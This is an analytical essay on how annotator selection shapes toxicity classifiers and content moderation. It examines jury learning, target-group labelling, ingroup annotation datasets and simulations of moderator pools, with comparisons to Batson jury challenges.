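The new model alone changes the verdict on comment A, and the moderator's choices alone change the verdict on B. On C, the moderator's choices reverse the model's change, so the comparison doesn't count their effect. The 13.6% could therefore be higher or lower than the true effect of jury composition.

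In the test with ten-person juries, the two models had errors of 0.27 and 0.41, so their predictions differed by at least 0.14 on average. Part of this difference arose because the jury model had information about who rated each comment, an advantage that the proposed control would remove.

Other figures suggest that composition has some effect of its own. The standard classifier's average error was 0.90 for annotators in general but 1.05 for the jurors the moderators selected, so the moderators had picked people for whom it was less accurate than average. (Jury learning's error for the same jurors was 0.62, about the same as for annotators in general.) The share of changed decisions also varied from moderator to moderator. Since they all used the same two models, this variation must have come from their choice of seats or from chance.

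The juries tended to change the verdicts on more divisive comments. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed about whether a comment was toxic 46.4% of the time when the juries changed its verdict and 37.2% of the time when they did not. With five ratings, a four-to-one split makes 40% of pairs disagree and a three-to-two split makes 60% disagree, so the changed comments were only somewhat more divisive. Gordon and colleagues conclude that jury learning has the biggest impact on the most divisive comments. But almost any change of model would produce this pattern, because comments that divide annotators tend to score near the threshold, where a small difference reverses the verdict.

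Gordon told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that in a simulation about 40% of the labels in a popular toxicity dataset flipped when other randomly chosen annotators supplied them. That is a larger share than the verdicts the moderators changed, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the labels came from majority votes among a few people, which are much less stable than the median of 100 predicted juries. The 40% is still evidence against treating the standard classifier's decisions as a neutral baseline.

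### Sixteen people and an imaginary platform

The 16 juries show that these moderators wanted proportions very different from the dataset's, but they are too few to show what moderators in general want. All 18 participants were under 35. Twelve were White, two Asian and three multiracial, and one did not say. Four were non-binary, a far higher share than among the annotators, which may help explain the seats participants gave to non-binary jurors. The researchers found the Discord moderators on a server where moderators discuss their work, so the sample probably favors people who already think about such questions.

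The moderators composed juries for an imaginary platform, which had no users to complain about a verdict and no owner to please. They also didn't see what their juries would decide, because the researchers computed the verdicts afterwards. The owner in the fictional news site scenario, by contrast, tries out several juries, compares their decisions and revises her choice with her community. Moderators who could do this might choose quite different juries.

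The form also left out sexual orientation, religiosity and past harassment, which were more closely related to ratings than race or gender were in Kumar and colleagues' data. Including them might have changed more verdicts with the same number of seats.

Gordon and colleagues repeated the study with ordinary platform users, who may feel they currently have no say in moderation. They also measured whether people would accept each algorithm's authority. Both sets of results are in a supplement. The figures of 2.9%, 31.5% and 13.6% come from the moderators alone.

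### Packing a jury

A practitioner can use the same form to silence a group. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could, through malice or carelessness, leave out the people a comment concerns, or seat racist jurors and get a racist model. They reply that jury learning improves how a classifier gets its standards but does not guarantee fair results. Every classifier follows somebody's judgments, and they think it is often better to choose those people explicitly than to inherit them from a large and somewhat random dataset. They add that there are established ways to recruit and train suitable people.

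This is a good answer when the practitioner means well, but jury learning also makes it easier for one who doesn't to introduce bias. Tilting a standard classifier toward a particular view usually means collecting new labels or tampering with old ones, whereas tilting a jury takes a few changes to a form. The practitioner could even use the search for a counterfactual jury to find the smallest change of seats that produces the desired verdict.

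A packed jury may also look balanced. Suppose 100 annotators qualify for seats reserved for Black jurors, and the model predicts that 30 of them will rate a disputed kind of comment below 0.5. A designer who can assign seats to named individuals could pick three of those 30 and truthfully report that the jury has three Black members.

### Who answers for a verdict

A platform could also present a removal as the jury's decision and avoid taking a position of its own. Gordon and colleagues raise this risk and trace it to questions their method leaves open: who composes the jury, which comments go to it, when a new jury is needed, and what happens if a human moderator disagrees with the verdict. They argue that organizations remain responsible for what their classifiers do and that the public should hold those organizations accountable.

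That reply assigns responsibility correctly but does not make it harder to evade. The threshold alone can decide a case. A comment that a jury rates 1.4 on average counts as toxic if the platform sets the threshold at 1 ("slightly toxic"), but not if the threshold is 2 ("moderately toxic"). A user who learns only that "a diverse jury of twelve" removed a comment would not know that the platform chose the threshold, or that the jurors never saw the comment.

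### Jurors' private details

A platform that reserves a jury seat for gay people must know which annotators are gay. Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers might recover such details from the system, or identify people by matching anonymous records to named ones through shared details such as age, education and race (record linkage). They suggest telling annotators about the danger before they sign up and using differential privacy, a set of techniques that add random noise so that the results barely depend on any one person's data.

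Noise does the most damage to small groups. In a group of five, each member strongly influences the result, so noise strong enough to hide one person also hides much of what distinguishes the group. Designers are most likely to reserve seats for rare groups, whose members are also the easiest to identify.

Consent is another problem. A model of someone who once rated 20 comments for a dollar can be used on any number of juries, for platforms that the person may find objectionable. Gordon and colleagues propose no way for that person to withdraw.

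### Jurors who never meet

Members of a courtroom jury talk to each other before they vote, and opposing parties can influence who serves. Gordon and colleagues reply that they never meant the comparison with a courtroom to be exact, and that deliberation has drawbacks, such as group polarization, in which like-minded people become more extreme after talking. They accept that involving the people affected in the selection would sometimes be better than leaving the choice to one practitioner.

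Leaving out deliberation has the advantage of consistency. *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021) cites earlier research suggesting that the first few remarks in a discussion can lead a jury to judge similar cases differently. Modeled jurors cannot influence each other in this way.

The jurors in jury learning also cannot persuade each other. In a real discussion, two people who recognize the coded insult could explain it to the other ten, and the jury might then agree that it is toxic. In jury learning, the other ten predicted ratings stay at 0 and the two are outvoted. The number of seats each group gets and who assigns them therefore matter more than they would in a courtroom.

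### What a Batson challenge requires

In US courts, lawyers can ask the judge to remove any number of potential jurors for cause, such as bias. They can also use peremptory challenges to strike a limited number without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not strike people because of their race. The Congressional Research Service's *Batson v. Kentucky and Federal Peremptory Challenge Law* (2022) describes how later rulings extended the ban to ethnicity and gender, to civil trials and to defense lawyers.

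A Batson challenge has three steps:

1. The objecting side points to evidence of discrimination, such as a pattern of strikes against one group.
2. The other side gives a neutral reason for each strike.
3. The objecting side can argue that the reason is a pretext, and the judge decides whether discrimination was the real motive.

Almost any reason is enough at step 2. The Supreme Court once ruled that a prosecutor's objection to a man's long, unkempt hair, mustache and beard was racially neutral. So the protection depends mostly on step 3, when the judge can check, for example, whether the lawyer kept White jurors to whom the same reason applied.

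The U.S. Supreme Court's *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026) concerned a Mississippi death penalty trial in which the prosecutor struck four of the five Black potential jurors. He said that one had come back to court 15 minutes late, two had brothers convicted of violent crimes, and the fourth was, like the defendant, a young unmarried father. The judge called each reason race neutral and moved on without letting the defense rebut it. A jury of eleven White people and one Black person, in a county that was about 40% Black, sentenced Terry Pitchford to death.

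The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the trial judge had wrongly omitted the third step and that the state's highest court had been unreasonable to conclude that Pitchford had waived his objection. The four dissenters thought the case did not meet the high bar for federal courts to overturn a state court's decision. Denning (2026) notes in *Case Summary* that the same prosecutor and judge had taken part in *Flowers v. Mississippi*, an earlier case in which the Supreme Court also found a Batson violation.

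### Contesting a published composition

Gordon and colleagues propose that any organization using a jury-based classifier disclose the jury's composition to the people affected by its decisions. They also propose opening the interactive interface to the public so that anyone could see how other juries would decide. They compare the debates that might follow to a Batson challenge.

An outsider with access to the interface could put the same comments to two juries and count the verdicts that differ. That is better evidence than a defense lawyer usually has, because nobody can rerun a trial with the four excluded jurors. To expose a packed jury, a critic could compare the people in the reserved seats with the rest of their group. If the three Black jurors rated disputed comments far lower than most Black annotators did, the platform would need to explain why it chose them.

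That check requires details about individual jurors that the platform has to protect, and opening the full interface to everyone would expose them. Publishing only the number of seats per group would be safer, but it would not reveal packing when the seat counts look balanced. An independent auditor with confidential access could examine individual jurors without publishing their details.

The proposal also has no judge to rule on objections. A platform could publish its jury's composition, hear an objection, answer that it chose the jury "for balance" and carry on. The inquiry would then end once a neutral reason had been given, as it did at Pitchford's trial. Going further would require someone outside the platform with the power to reject the reason and order a different jury.

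That person also could not simply apply the Batson rule. The rule gives nobody a right to sit on a particular jury, but it forbids excluding anyone because of race, and reserving a seat for a Black juror excludes everyone who is not Black from that seat. *The Evolving Debate Over Batson's Procedures for Peremptory Challenges*, an article from the National Association of Attorneys General, quotes the view that strikes expressing stereotypes about race or gender undermine the jury's representative function. Some of the moderators came close to this kind of stereotyping. Three gave groups more or less voice according to what they expected those groups to find toxic, and one cut the seats of groups that might harm minorities.

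A rule for modeled juries would have to allow selection by group but examine its purpose. The rule could allow extra seats for women on juries that judge comments about women, because those comments affect them, but it should not allow extra seats for whichever group is most tolerant of a profitable kind of post. The date when a platform chose its jury would be useful evidence of purpose, since a platform that fixed its jury before seeing any verdicts could not have picked the jurors to get a particular result.

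US constitutional law would probably not force a platform to accept such a rule. As the Congressional Research Service explains, racial discrimination violates equal protection only where the state is involved. The Supreme Court applied Batson to private parties in civil trials partly because they were helping to select a governmental body, and a company's modeled jury is not a governmental body. Unless legislators required outside review, the platform would have to agree to let an outside reviewer overrule it.

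## Following the group that a statement targets

A well-meaning practitioner can still compose a bad jury. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, point out that people who don't know how a community talks may not realize whom a comment attacks, so they may not know which jurors to choose. Confirmation bias may also lead them to pick jurors who share their own view. Fleisig and colleagues instead set a rule in advance, which is to follow the target group, the people a statement is about. Their system identifies which group a comment may harm and predicts how members of that group would rate it. Jury learning can also change the jury with the topic, but a person has to decide which jurors to use for each topic.

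The prediction is mainly a warning. When the target group's predicted ratings differ from the majority's label, a platform can treat the label as a possible mistake or send the comment to a human moderator.

### Predicting the target and its ratings

The first of the system's two parts predicts ratings. To build it, Fleisig and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, on Jigsaw's toxicity data and then on the individual ratings in Kumar and colleagues' dataset. Jury learning represents each annotator by a list of numbers, but this model takes a description in plain English. The description might state that the annotator is a straight White woman aged 55 to 64 who has a bachelor's degree and thinks religion is very important. A second passage gives her answers to a survey about life online, such as whether toxic comments have targeted her and how serious a problem she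 thinks they are. Plain English lets the model use what it has learned about such people from other texts, presumably including stereotypes.

The second part predicts which groups a statement targets. Fleisig and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about 35,000 posts from Social Bias Frames, a dataset in which people had named the groups each post demeans. The model lists the groups, and a program converts variants such as "Latinx folks" to one standard name. The program then looks for that name in the descriptions of the annotators, and the first part predicts a rating for everyone who matches.

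The table shows the mean absolute error (MAE) for all annotators, whether or not a comment targeted them.

| Information given to the model | MAE, individual ratings | MAE, average rating of a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Text and demographics | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Text and survey answers | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Text, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 | 0.41 |

Survey answers help as much as demographics do, and the two together reduce the error on individual ratings by 22%. The combination may work partly by identifying individual annotators. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one annotator, so a full description usually fits only one person. The researchers split the data by comment, so the same person's ratings can appear in both the training and test sets. The model can therefore learn to associate a description with one person's rating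 habits.

A description that fits only one person works much like an ID number. This weakens one advantage that Fleisig and colleagues claim for the method, which is that it avoids tracking annotators by ID number. They also found that a less revealing description, with only an annotator's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem, gave the same error as full demographics (0.79).

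For members of the target group, the error fell from 0.89 to 0.73 on individual ratings and from 0.76 to 0.59 on the members' average. Fleisig and colleagues don't report how many ratings these figures are based on. The test set has 5,000 comments with five ratings each, but the figures include only ratings by members of the predicted target group. LGBTQ+ people make up 16% of the annotators, so they supply an average of 0.8 ratings per comment, while women supply 2.6. Comments about women therefore probably have a large effect on the result, which makes it weaker evidence about small groups.

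The test also doesn't penalize the system for naming the wrong target. Kumar and colleagues' dataset doesn't record whom a comment attacks, so the researchers scored the predictions for members of whichever group the system named. If the system mistakes an attack on Black people for an attack on women, the test compares women's predicted ratings with women's actual ratings, and the system may still get an excellent score.

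Fleisig and colleagues checked the targets separately by labeling 100 comments by hand. The system's list of groups was exactly right for 58% of them and at least partly right for 81%. Race accounted for 33% of the groups it missed and religion for 23%. Even a correct target may not help when the group is religious, because the annotator descriptions record how important religion is to a person but not which religion it is. The system therefore cannot find Muslim annotators for an attack on Muslims.

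### Eight groups rate posts about themselves

For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited members of target groups directly. Their dataset covers posts about Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people and about women. The 828 annotators, all living in the United States, gave about 40,000 ratings to 6,822 posts. Each post received six ratings, three from members of the target group (the ingroup) and three from people outside it (the outgroup). Suvarna and colleagues treat the ingroup's ratings as correct.

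The posts are based on 2,520 statements from Toxigen, a collection of machine-generated remarks about minorities. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a hostile and a harmless Reddit-style conversation around each statement, and the researchers kept the 4,302 versions that human reviewers found realistic. Each Toxigen statement is labeled with the group it is about, so the study avoids the errors a platform would make in predicting targets.

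Annotators rated how toxic, offensive or harmful a post was *to the target group* on a scale from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 counted as toxic. All annotators therefore had to judge how a post would affect other people, but outgroup annotators had to guess about a group they didn't belong to.

The ingroup and outgroup labels disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Some of this disagreement would occur even if the groups thought alike, because each label comes from only three people. If 60% of each group considered a post toxic, a panel of three would label it toxic by majority vote 65% of the time, and two such panels would disagree 46% of the time. Comparing two ingroup panels would show how much of the 27.5% is chance, but Suvarna and colleagues don't report this.

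Outgroup annotators more often saw harm that the ingroup did not in posts about women and about Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people. In posts about Asian people, they more often missed harm that the ingroup saw. The two kinds of disagreement were closer to balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Chance doesn't explain the direction of the disagreement, since both kinds would be about equally common if the groups judged alike. Following the target group would thus mean removing fewer posts about some groups and more about others.

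The wording of the question may have contributed, since people who try to imagine a group's reaction may overestimate it. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, analyzed about 136,000 labels on real posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. They found the opposite tendency, with annotators who shared a trait with the target seeing slightly more hate than other annotators did, though not for every group.

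Averages also don't show which comments each group objects to. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) examined the comments about people of color in the same collection of posts. White annotators gave slightly higher hate scores on average. They were more sensitive to explicit attacks, while annotators of color were more sensitive to remarks whose meaning depends on context. A platform that switched from one group's judgments to the other's might remove different comments while the total stayed about the same.

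### How moderation tools compare with ingroup ratings

Suvarna and colleagues tested existing tools on 669 posts, treating the ingroup's labels as correct. They also trained two open models, from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, on the ingroup's labels for the remaining posts. The table gives each model's accuracy and its F1 score, which is high only if a model catches most toxic posts without flagging many harmless ones. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two, assuming that 40% of the test posts are toxic, as in the full dataset.

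| Model | Accuracy | F1 (out of 100) | Posts flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 58.6% | 20.6 | 12% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 63.6% | 32.2 | 14% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.7% | 56.3 | 32% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 69.7% | 71.2 | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 64.3% | 64.7 | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on ingroup labels | 75.2% | 71.8 | 48% |
| Gemma 3 12B, trained on ingroup labels | 74.7% | 71.2 | 48% |

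A program that called every post harmless would score about 60%, slightly better than Perspective. Perspective and OpenAI Moderation missed most of what the ingroup considered toxic, partly because the researchers counted a Perspective score as toxic only above 0.7. A lower cutoff would have caught more. The general-purpose models flagged far too much. Training on ingroup labels made Llama flag fewer posts, but still about four times as many as Perspective. Following the target group could therefore mean more removals or fewer, depending partly on the tool a platform uses now.

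Most of the gain of 10.9 percentage points over the untrained Llama model came from training on people's ratings of this kind of post, regardless of which group gave them. When Suvarna and colleagues trained the same model on outgroup labels, it reached 72.3%, eight points above the untrained model. Labels that combined both groups gave 74.9%, only 0.3 points below the ingroup labels, a difference of two posts out of 669. The ingroup-trained model also had an advantage because the answer key came from the ingroup. With outgroup labels as the key, the order might well reverse. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn the ingroup's standard, but it cannot establish whether that standard is the right one.

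### Stake and experience

Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons for following the target group. Its members have the greatest stake in the decision because they suffer the harm, and they probably have the most relevant experience of it. Suvarna and colleagues also argue for using ingroup ratings as the standard, mainly because community membership and experience shape what people recognize as toxic.

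The argument from experience is a claim about who judges well, so evidence can support or weaken it. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) found that novice annotators applied the label "hate speech" more often to posts that mentioned groups they considered competent, and were less alert to hate against groups they stereotyped as incompetent. Outsiders may therefore overlook attacks on groups they are prejudiced against, which is some reason to distrust their judgments.

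Members of a targeted group may not judge harm differently from other people. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, asked 104 people to rate ambiguous machine-written posts about immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality. The researchers kept only posts that someone with direct experience of the topic would plausibly read differently, and they selected half the annotators for such experience, such as migrants to rate posts about immigration. These annotators found the posts more relevant to themselves (3.38 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.97 for the others), but their harm ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.61). A sample this small could miss a modest difference, but because the posts were chosen to reveal one, the result is still evidence against using group membership as a stand-in for insight.

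Prompting people to think about their experience had a clearer effect. Before rating the posts, some annotators discussed the topic with a chatbot that asked about their lives, and then received a written summary of what they had told it. Their average harm rating was 3.12, compared with 2.78 for annotators who skipped this step. The increase was larger among people whom the researchers had not selected for experience. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may have guessed from the conversation which answer the researchers wanted. They doubt that this explains the whole increase, because annotators who had the conversation also agreed with one another less.

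The weak link between membership and judgment strengthens the case for choosing annotators who have recognized coded insults before, whatever their background.

The argument from stake avoids these difficulties, because people can have a right to a say in what happens to them even if they judge no better than anyone else. But removing a comment also affects its author, who sometimes belongs to the target group. Almost any group can also be a target. The target groups in Fleisig and colleagues' system included "racist" and "educated". A comment that condemns racists affects them, but hardly anyone would let racists decide whether it stays up. The rule therefore needs a list of groups that deserve priority, and stake alone doesn't determine which groups belong on it. Suvarna and colleagues chose eight groups that are frequent targets of hate in North America and had enough members available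 as annotators.

Fleisig and colleagues accept that putting the target group first is a moral position that not everyone shares. Like Gordon and colleagues, they prefer an explicit choice to one hidden in a majority vote. This is a good argument for stating a rule, but it supports any stated rule equally, including one that gives everyone the same weight.

### Disagreement inside the target group

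Following a group is simplest when its members agree. A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. In ModelCitizens, it ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women.

Christina Chance and Saadia Gabriel, who co-wrote that study, later worked on a harder case. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) examines slurs that members of the insulted group also use among themselves with pride or affection. For each of three slurs, six to nine members of the group answered questions about 100 posts. Average agreement was 0.21 for a slur against women, 0.15 for one against gay people and 0.06 for one against Black people. Agreement did not exceed 0.33 on any question. The samples are tiny, so the figures are rough. But the annotators came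 from professional networks for AI researchers, and a broader sample of each community might well agree even less.

Part of the problem was that Perspective's scores did not account for whether the author belonged to the targeted group. The annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech if the author belonged to the group, and if the author did not. For the slur against Black people, Perspective's scores differed from the share of annotators who said yes by an average of 0.14 if the author was an outsider, but by 0.42 if the author was Black. The tool in effect scores every post as if an outsider wrote it. Even a model that predicts the target group's judgments well could make this mistake if it is given only the text.

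Agreement among ingroup annotators is not always low. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), which also uses ingroup labels as its standard, annotators identified emotions in tweets, some of them in African American English. Agreement on joy and anger was highest among ingroup annotators. Knowing a dialect may help people agree on whether a tweet written in it expresses anger. Whether a slur is acceptable also depends on personal boundaries, which can differ between people with the same knowledge.

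Disagreement within the targeted group weakens the argument from experience more than the argument from stake. If people with similar experience reach opposite conclusions, experience doesn't settle whether the post is harmful. A group with a stake in the decision can still claim the right to make it, but averaging its members' ratings hides their disagreement, as it also does when jury seats are assigned by group.

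It also matters which members of the group are chosen. All the Jewish ingroup annotators in ModelCitizens were White, and 90% were men. With three ingroup annotators per post, many posts about Jews must have had no Jewish woman among their judges.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest predicting how much a target group's ratings will vary and sending divisive comments to human moderators. Their system predicted this variance with an average error of 1.22, down from 1.69 without information about annotators. That error is still too large to reliably distinguish agreement from a split where half the group rates a comment 1 and the other half rates it 3, since the variance of such a split is only 1.

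### Several targets, or a disputed one

When a comment targets several groups, Fleisig and colleagues combine them into one group that includes everyone who belongs to any of them. This barely reduces accuracy, since *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations* (Fleisig, 2026) reports that the error on individual ratings changed by at most 0.02 for comments with up to four targets.

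The combined average can still hide a small group's judgments. Suppose the system decides that a comment targets both women and transgender people. It finds 100 women who are not transgender, with an average predicted rating of 0.5, and four transgender people, with an average of 3. The combined average is 0.6, so with a threshold of 1 the comment stays up. The larger group has outvoted the smaller one, which the rule was supposed to prevent. If the two groups counted equally, the average would be 1.75 and the comment would come down, but each transgender annotator would have 25 times as much influence as each of the 100 women.

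People also disagree about who the target is. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) compared annotations by experts, crowd workers and ChatGPT. Even when annotators agreed that a comment targeted somebody, Cohen's kappa for the "other target" category was only 0.11 to 0.26, where 0 again means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A post that accuses a religious community of mistreating women might count as an attack on the religion, a defense of women, or both. Whoever names the target therefore also decides whose ratings count, much as a practitioner does when composing a jury.

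The rule is weakest on coded insults. The system has to identify the target before it can use that group's judgments, but outsiders don't recognize a coded insult. If the people who labeled targets in the training data missed the code, the system will probably miss it too and won't use the judgments of the people who would have understood it.

Instead of searching for a target, a platform could predict every group's average rating of each comment and send the comment to a moderator whenever any group is predicted to object strongly. This would work only if the rating model had learned the code from the group's own past ratings. It would also raise many false alarms, because the predicted averages for target groups were off by 0.59 on average. With dozens of groups to check, at least one would often appear to object to a harmless comment.

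## Who is protected when the moderator pool changes

Choosing whose judgments count also affects which users see less of what they find toxic. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, simulated this effect for moderator teams with different demographic makeups. They reused Kumar and colleagues' dataset, in which annotators had also said whether each comment should be allowed, should be removed, or whether it "depends on the context". Chen and Lee counted only the "should be removed" answers, 15.4% of the total, as decisions to remove.

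### Who asks for removal

Chen and Lee compared people who had judged the same comments, holding age, education and politics constant. The probability of asking for removal was 0.33 for women and 0.30 for men. It was 0.33 for lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) annotators and 0.31 for others. Asian annotators (0.39), Black annotators (0.35) and Hispanic annotators (0.33) asked for removal more often than White annotators did. These figures are about twice the overall rate because the comparison must exclude comments on which everyone made the same decision, which were more than half of the total.

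The order of the Asian and Black figures is doubtful. The regression behind them would put Black annotators first, because their odds of asking for removal are 1.59 times those of White annotators, compared with 1.34 times for Asian annotators.

Whether people want a comment removed depends on more than how toxic they find it. Women rated the same comments 0.03 points less toxic than men did on a scale from 0 to 4, but wanted more of them removed. Black annotators rated comments 0.30 points more toxic than White annotators did, but their removal decisions followed their own ratings less closely. The regression implies that for comments they had rated harmless, their odds of asking for removal were about three times those of White annotators. For comments they had rated extremely toxic, their odds were about 0.4 times those of White annotators. Some people object to removal on principle. Kumar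 and colleagues found that 30% of participants never chose to remove a comment, and a tenth of that group had rated at least one comment extremely toxic.

The gap between women and men also depends on whom a comment targets. In *Gender Differences in Demanding Moderation*, women were again more likely than men to want moderation, but the gap ranged from 12% for comments targeting LGBTQ people to 1% for those targeting billionaires.

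### Twenty moderators at a time

Each run of the simulation has four steps:

1. Draw 20 annotators with a chosen demographic makeup to serve as moderators.
2. Collect every comment that at least one of them rated.
3. For each comment, pick one moderator at random from those who rated it, and let that person's recorded answer decide whether the comment is removed.
4. For each group of users, compare the average toxicity rating its members gave to all the collected comments with their average for the comments that remain.

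Chen and Lee ran this 2,000 times for each makeup, with a new team every time. Their main measure is the relative toxicity reduction. If women's average rating is 1.0 before moderation and 0.8 afterwards, the reduction for women is 20%.

The 20 moderators almost always decide alone. Each rated about 31 comments, and two people drawn at random from more than 16,000 seldom rated the same ones. A run therefore covers about 600 comments, nearly all of which have only one eligible moderator.

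### Changing one attribute at a time

Men and women in a sample may also differ in age, race or education, so a team with more men could behave differently for reasons unrelated to gender. Chen and Lee handled this with raking, which the Pew Research Center describes as the most common weighting method in opinion surveys. Raking gives each person a weight and adjusts the weights for one trait after another until the weighted sample has the intended mix on every trait. Here the weights set each annotator's chance of joining the team.

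Suppose that in a sample of 100 people, half are male and half have a degree. A researcher wants a pool that is 80% male but has the same share of graduates.

| Step | Men with degree | Men without | Women with degree | Women without | All men | All graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Set men to 80 | 48 | 32 | 8 | 12 | 80 | 56 |
| Set graduates to 50 | 42.9 | 36.4 | 7.1 | 13.6 | 79.2 | 50 |
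| Set men to 80 again | 43.3 | 36.7 | 6.9 | 13.1 | 80 | 50.2 |

Increasing the share of men also raised the share of graduates to 56%, because men were more likely than women to have degrees. Correcting the share of graduates then changed the share of men slightly, and a few more rounds of correction would bring both to their targets.

Raking holds constant only the traits a researcher includes. Chen and Lee included age, race, gender, education and LGB status, but not politics. Liberals' odds of asking for removal were about 25% lower than conservatives', a bigger gap than between women and men. A pool with more LGB moderators probably also has more liberals, so some of the effect of adding LGB moderators may be due to political views.

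Raking also can't turn volunteers for online surveys into a random sample of the public. A pool weighted to match the US population still consists of people who chose to do small tasks on Mechanical Turk. Pew cites two studies in which demographic weighting often reduced the bias of volunteer samples only a little, and sometimes made it worse.

### Which users benefit

As the share of men among the moderators rose from 10% to 90%, the toxicity reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Men had their largest reduction under mostly male teams. When nearly all the moderators were non-LGB, the reduction was about 10% for LGB users and 18% for others. LGB users reached the same reduction as others only when LGB people made up more than about 40% of the team. Black users had a reduction of nearly 30% under mostly Black teams, but the lowest of any racial group under almost every other team makeup.

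Chen and Lee also simulated four pools modeled on real populations. One matched the US population as measured by the 2024 General Social Survey. Two came from their own survey, in which 230 people said they had moderated online content and 931 said they had not. The fourth matched 595 Reddit moderators, about three quarters of them men, on gender, age and education only.

A moderator pool that matched the US population did not protect all groups equally. It reduced toxicity by 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men, while the Reddit pool reduced it by 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men. In all four pools, Black users had the smallest reduction of the four racial groups, between 10.6% and 13.5%. The reduction for LGB users was 9.3% to 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for other users.

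### When several moderators vote

Most comments have only five ratings, too few to form panels from a chosen pool. To test majority rules, Chen and Lee predicted the missing decisions with a model much like the one in jury learning. Its ROC AUC for individual removal decisions was 0.84, compared with 0.74 for a model given only the text.

Majority voting made parity harder to reach. When at least three of five moderators had to agree on a removal, LGB users saw the same reduction as other users only when about 70% of moderators were LGB, and Black users saw the same reduction as White users when about 60% were Black. In the four realistic pools, the reduction was 4.1 to 5.6 percentage points smaller for Black users than for White users, and 4.2 to 6.4 points smaller for LGB users than for others. When a majority of twenty moderators had to agree, the gap was still at least 3.5 points for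 both groups.

A representative pool can fail a small group because the group has few votes in it. Suppose every member of a group would remove a comment and nobody else would. The table gives the chance that the comment is removed under three rules. The first two columns match the LGB and Black shares of the US population in the survey Chen and Lee used.

| Rule for removal | Group is 6% of the pool | Group is 15% | Group is 50% |
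|---|---|---|---|
| One moderator decides | 6% | 15% | 50% |
| At least three of five agree | 0.2% | 2.7% | 50% |
| Any one of five objects | 27% | 56% | 97% |

When one person decides each case, a group that makes up 15% of the pool gets its way in proportion to its size. Majority voting nearly erases the group's influence, even though the pool is perfectly representative. Giving the group half the seats would restore its chances, but each of its members would then have almost six times as much influence as anyone else. A designer has to choose between equal influence for each person and equal protection for each group, or use a training objective that directly favors the worst-off group.

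In Chen and Lee's simulation, letting any one of five moderators remove a comment widened the gaps between groups. LGB users trailed others by 7.6 to 15.6 points. The rule gives every moderator the same veto, so the majority's additional objections also succeed more often.

Mansbridge (1999) argues in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* that in deliberation, a single representative can in theory supply a perspective that the others lack. When an assembly only counts votes, each group needs power in proportion to its numbers, along with safeguards such as strong protections for minority rights. The simulated moderators, like the jurors in jury learning, only vote, so a group's presence on the team achieves little unless it has enough votes to win.

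Mansbridge also warns that a veto for disadvantaged groups favors the status quo and raises the question of which groups deserve one. In content moderation, the status quo depends on the platform's default. A veto over publishing comments leads to more removals, while a veto over removing comments keeps more of them up.

The problem resembles what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a persistent minority, a group that always loses votes even if the majority means well. But such a group has to vote as a bloc, and these groups don't. LGB annotators asked for removal only slightly more often than others, and overall agreement between annotators was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14). A small group is therefore most clearly outvoted on the comments where its members do agree, such as those containing a coded insult. Chen and Lee's averages don't show how common those comments are.

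### Moderators who help set their own group's score

Chen and Lee score each comment for a group by averaging the toxicity ratings of every group member who rated it, even if that member also made the removal decision. This can create an ingroup effect even when the groups have identical standards.

Suppose one person from group A and one from group B rate every comment. Each rating is equally likely to be 0 or 3, independently of the other person's rating, so each group's average is 1.5. Each person would remove every comment they rate 3 and keep the rest. If the person from A decides which comments to remove, A's average rating for the remaining comments falls to 0, while B's stays at 1.5. If the person from B decides, the result is reversed. In the simulation, the decider's group would therefore appear perfectly protected and the other group not protected at all, even though both groups'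 ratings have the same distribution.

The effect is strongest for groups with few annotators, because often only one member of such a group rated a given comment. Chen and Lee's counts of ratings can be used to estimate how much weight a moderator's own rating carries in their group's score for the comments they decide.

| Group | Comments with any rating from the group | Average weight of the moderator's own rating |
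|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 12% | 93% |
| Asian | 27% | 88% |
| Black | 48% | 78% |
| LGB | 56% | 72% |
| Men | 95% | 41% |
| Women | 97% | 38% |
| White | 100% | 28% |

The results for Hispanic users show how much this can matter. Their toxicity reduction was 26.6% with the pool matching the US population, but only about 15% with the Reddit pool and the pool of people with moderation experience. The first pool is 14% Hispanic, or about three moderators in 20. Those three rated about 80 comments, so all 80 have a Hispanic rating. The other 17 rated more than 500, of which only about 50 have a Hispanic rating. Hispanic moderators therefore decided about 60% of the comments that counted for Hispanic users, and their own ratings largely set the score. In the pool with moderation experience, which is 2% Hispanic, they decided less than 20%.

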